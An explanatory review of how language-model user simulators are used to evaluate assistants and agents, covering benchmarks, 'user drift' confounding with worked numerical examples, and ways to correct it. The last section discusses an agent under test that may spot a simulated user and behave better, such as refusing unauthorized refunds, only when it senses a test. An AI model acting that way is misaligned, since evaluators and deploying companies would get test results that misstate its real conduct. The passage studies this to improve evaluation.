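UserLM-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, had mixed results on τ-bench, with an overall index of 62.0. It scored 80.0 for reactions to trouble, higher than most of the general-purpose models. But it used nearly twice as many names, numbers and other identifiers per turn as people did, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Training on ordinary chats evidently doesn't teach a model to follow a detailed role in a retail task.

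*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trains a model on real users' messages, then rewards it for replies that are hard to distinguish from the user's own. With language models as judges, this model beat one trained only to imitate users and one rewarded for matching the content of real replies, on both Reddit posts and chats. It matched that content about as well as the model rewarded for doing so. GPT-5, a far more capable model, was not much better at the task than an 8-billion-parameter model without this training. This is good evidence that training on real users' messages helps, at least for predicting individual replies.

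Predicting the next turn has an advantage as a test because the person's actual next turn is on record. *Sim4IA-Bench* (Kruff, Kreutz and colleagues, 2025) contains 160 sessions of people searching for academic papers. For 70 of them, simulators had to predict the final query from the earlier part of the session, with ten guesses per session. The measures include how similar the predicted and real queries are in meaning and how many search results they share. Researchers have not agreed on which measures make a simulator valid, and a person could reasonably have typed several different queries next.

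*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) labels real and simulated conversations by eight features, including intent, emotion, errors and message length, and compares how often each label occurs in the two populations. A simulator does well if it produces the right mix of users, even if no single conversation matches a real one. The paper warns that current simulators may still make chatbots look better than they are.

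Developers who only want to choose between assistants can tolerate some inflation in scores. If a simulator adds ten points to every assistant's score, the ranking is still correct. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 18 mathematics and writing assistants by Yao Dou and co-authors, in which simulators with a detailed user profile agreed better with human ratings. For customer-service agents, they suggest using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. The developer should report whether the ranking stays the same.

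### When the treatment changes the user

Simulated users appeal to researchers because they can try two treatments on the same described person without one affecting the other. The description is short, though, and the model has to fill in the rest. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches, one who discusses exercise in technical terms and one who discusses it in general terms. The model may play a serious athlete with the technical coach and a much less active man with the other.

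Suppose a developer compares a plainly worded software assistant with a technically worded one. Expert users give either version an average score of 0.6, and novices give either version 0.4, so the wording has no effect on anyone. The prompt doesn't specify whether the user is an expert. With plain wording the model plays an expert in 50 percent of runs, and with technical wording it plays one in 70 percent:

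plain: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50
technical: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

The technical version appears to be better by 0.04. More runs would only measure this false effect more precisely.

In general, if L is the description in the prompt and x stands for everything about the user that it leaves out, the average outcome under treatment a is

Σₓ P(x | a, L) · E[Y | a, x, L]

In a randomized trial with people, the first factor is P(x | L), the same for both treatments, because assigning someone to a treatment can't change who they already were. A language model learned from text in which treatments and people go together, since athletes choose technical coaches. It therefore draws x from a distribution that depends on a. Lin and colleagues call the resulting change in the simulated population user drift, and show that

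true effect = observed effect − selection bias

where the selection bias is the change in outcome due to drift alone. Here that is 0.04, which leaves a true effect of 0.

Drift can also hide a real effect. Suppose technical wording raises everyone's score by 0.04, to 0.64 for experts and 0.44 for novices, but the model now plays an expert in only 30 percent of runs. The average is then 0.3 × 0.64 + 0.7 × 0.44 = 0.50, the same as for plain wording.

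In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) asked GPT-4o-mini, as a simulated shopper, whether it would buy each of 40 grocery products at prices from zero to twice the normal price. They also asked 1,000 people similar questions and kept the answers of 991. People bought less as the price rose, but the simulated shoppers bought most at intermediate prices, even when the researchers excluded the price of zero.

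The researchers then asked the model about things that the experiment was supposed to hold constant. When the current price was higher, the model's answers also gave higher figures for the price paid last time and for the prices of competing products. Those answers are reasonable for a price seen in an ordinary shop, where expensive products tend to have expensive rivals, but wrong for a price that an experimenter picked at random.

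Simulated experiments can still be informative. Gui and Toubia cite a 2024 study by Hewitt and co-authors in which GPT-4's predictions for 70 American experiments correlated at 0.85 with the effects people showed, although the predicted effects were too large. They also cite a study in which simulations reproduced about half of the effects in 11 behavioral economics experiments. A researcher might reasonably use such predictions to decide which experiments to run with people, but they are weak grounds for skipping an experiment.

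### Detecting and correcting drift

One way to detect drift is to ask the simulated user about something the treatment could not have changed, such as race or citizenship. Epidemiologists call this a negative control outcome. Lin and colleagues measure how much the answers differ between treatments with the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ_z |P(z | A = 1, L) − P(z | A = 0, L)|

where z is a possible answer and A is the treatment. In the software example, asking whether the user is an expert would give ½(|0.7 − 0.5| + |0.3 − 0.5|) = 0.2.

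Samples differ by chance, so a distance above zero does not prove drift. For a yes-or-no trait that half the simulated users have, the average distance without any drift would be about 0.10 with 30 runs per treatment and about 0.25 with five. A distance near zero on one trait, such as race, does not prove stability either, since the treatment might change another, such as the user's expertise.

The team tested six models in two kinds of experiment. In one, a simulated respondent read a statement for or against making immigration enforcement a priority, then answered a survey question about it. In the other, an agent praised or criticized a book or film, and the simulated user said how likely they were to read or watch it. For most models, the answers to the control questions differed substantially between treatments, though for two models they differed very little in the film experiment.

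Some of these controls are better than others. A political statement can't change anyone's race, but it might change how people answer a question about terrorism a moment later. The survey controls included several such questions, so differences in the answers could be genuine responses to the statement rather than signs of a different person.

The two models that drifted little in the film experiment were the smallest and oldest. Lin and colleagues suggest that more capable models drift more because they infer more from context. But one of those two models drifted more than any other in the survey, so the film result is only weak evidence that better models will make the problem worse.

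To correct for drift, the team fills in the missing description:

1. Run both treatments with a short persona.
2. In separate copies of each conversation, ask for the outcome, the control answers and some further traits.
3. Pick one run at random from either treatment and add its traits to the persona.
4. Repeat with the longer persona under both treatments until the control answers are similar enough.

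In the software example, this would make the user an expert in 60 percent of personas, halfway between 50 and 70. Both versions would then score 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and the false effect would disappear.

The correction usually reduced drift. Drift fell as the personas grew in the survey experiment and in many of the book and film experiments, though it hardly changed for GPT-OSS-20B. Adding region, income, education and marital status initially increased drift in several models, while adding questions closely related to the treatment and outcome reduced it. Estimated effects changed over the first few rounds and then settled, but they could still be wrong, and the team did not compare the corrected effects with those in a matching experiment on people.

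Gui and Toubia found that adding demographic details to the description improved their demand curves but did not fix them. Adding a competitor's price to the description would remove one source of confounding, but it would also draw the model's attention to a price that many real shoppers never check.

Gui and Toubia propose telling the model about the experiment's design. Researchers normally keep this from human participants, who might otherwise give the answers they think the researcher wants. But a language model told that the experimenter varied the price has less reason to treat the price as a clue about the shop or the customer. This improved the results for every model they tested, including models that reason before answering. A model told about the design could also produce the textbook result instead of the human one, so researchers still need to check the method against real responses,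 as Gui and Toubia did with their shoppers.

### Agents that may recognize a simulated user

The agent under test is usually a language model too, and it may respond to signs that its user is also a language model. Suppose an agent refuses 95 percent of unauthorized refund requests in simulation. If it refuses partly because the conversation looks like a test, it may approve more of these requests from real customers. The simulated refusal rate would then depend partly on a cause that is absent in deployment.

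Simulated users write differently from people. On 50 τ-bench tasks, GPT-5-mini, simulating the user, used a long dash in 59 percent of its turns, compared with 1.7 percent for people. Persona instructions meant to make it more human raised its rate to 73 percent.

A language model can detect such differences when asked to. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) compares 998 messages that real users sent to chatbots with a language model's reconstructions of them. A language-model judge scored each message for how much it resembled a real user's. The real messages averaged 4.07 and the reconstructions 2.94, with the largest gap in the pacing of information.

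This shows that the information is there, not that agents use it. The judge had instructions to look for it, while an agent handling a return has other work to do. An agent can also do better with simulated users without recognizing them, because a complete request is easier to handle than a vague one.

A developer could separate these explanations by rewriting real customers' messages in a simulator's style, keeping the facts and their order the same, and running the agent on both versions. If the agent behaved differently, the style would be responsible. Showing that the agent classified the user as simulated, and that this affected its decision, would require intervening on its internals. Researchers with access to the agent's activations could try an interchange intervention on one that differs between real and simulated users. Without that access, they can test only the effect of the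 wording.

Making simulators harder to recognize would reduce the problem. The same paper adds a direction, the role vector, to the simulator's activations to make it write less like an assistant. Human raters' average score for communication style rose from 2.23 without the vector to 3.29 with it. A simulator improved this way might still give the agent too much help, so its success rates would need to be compared again with those from people.
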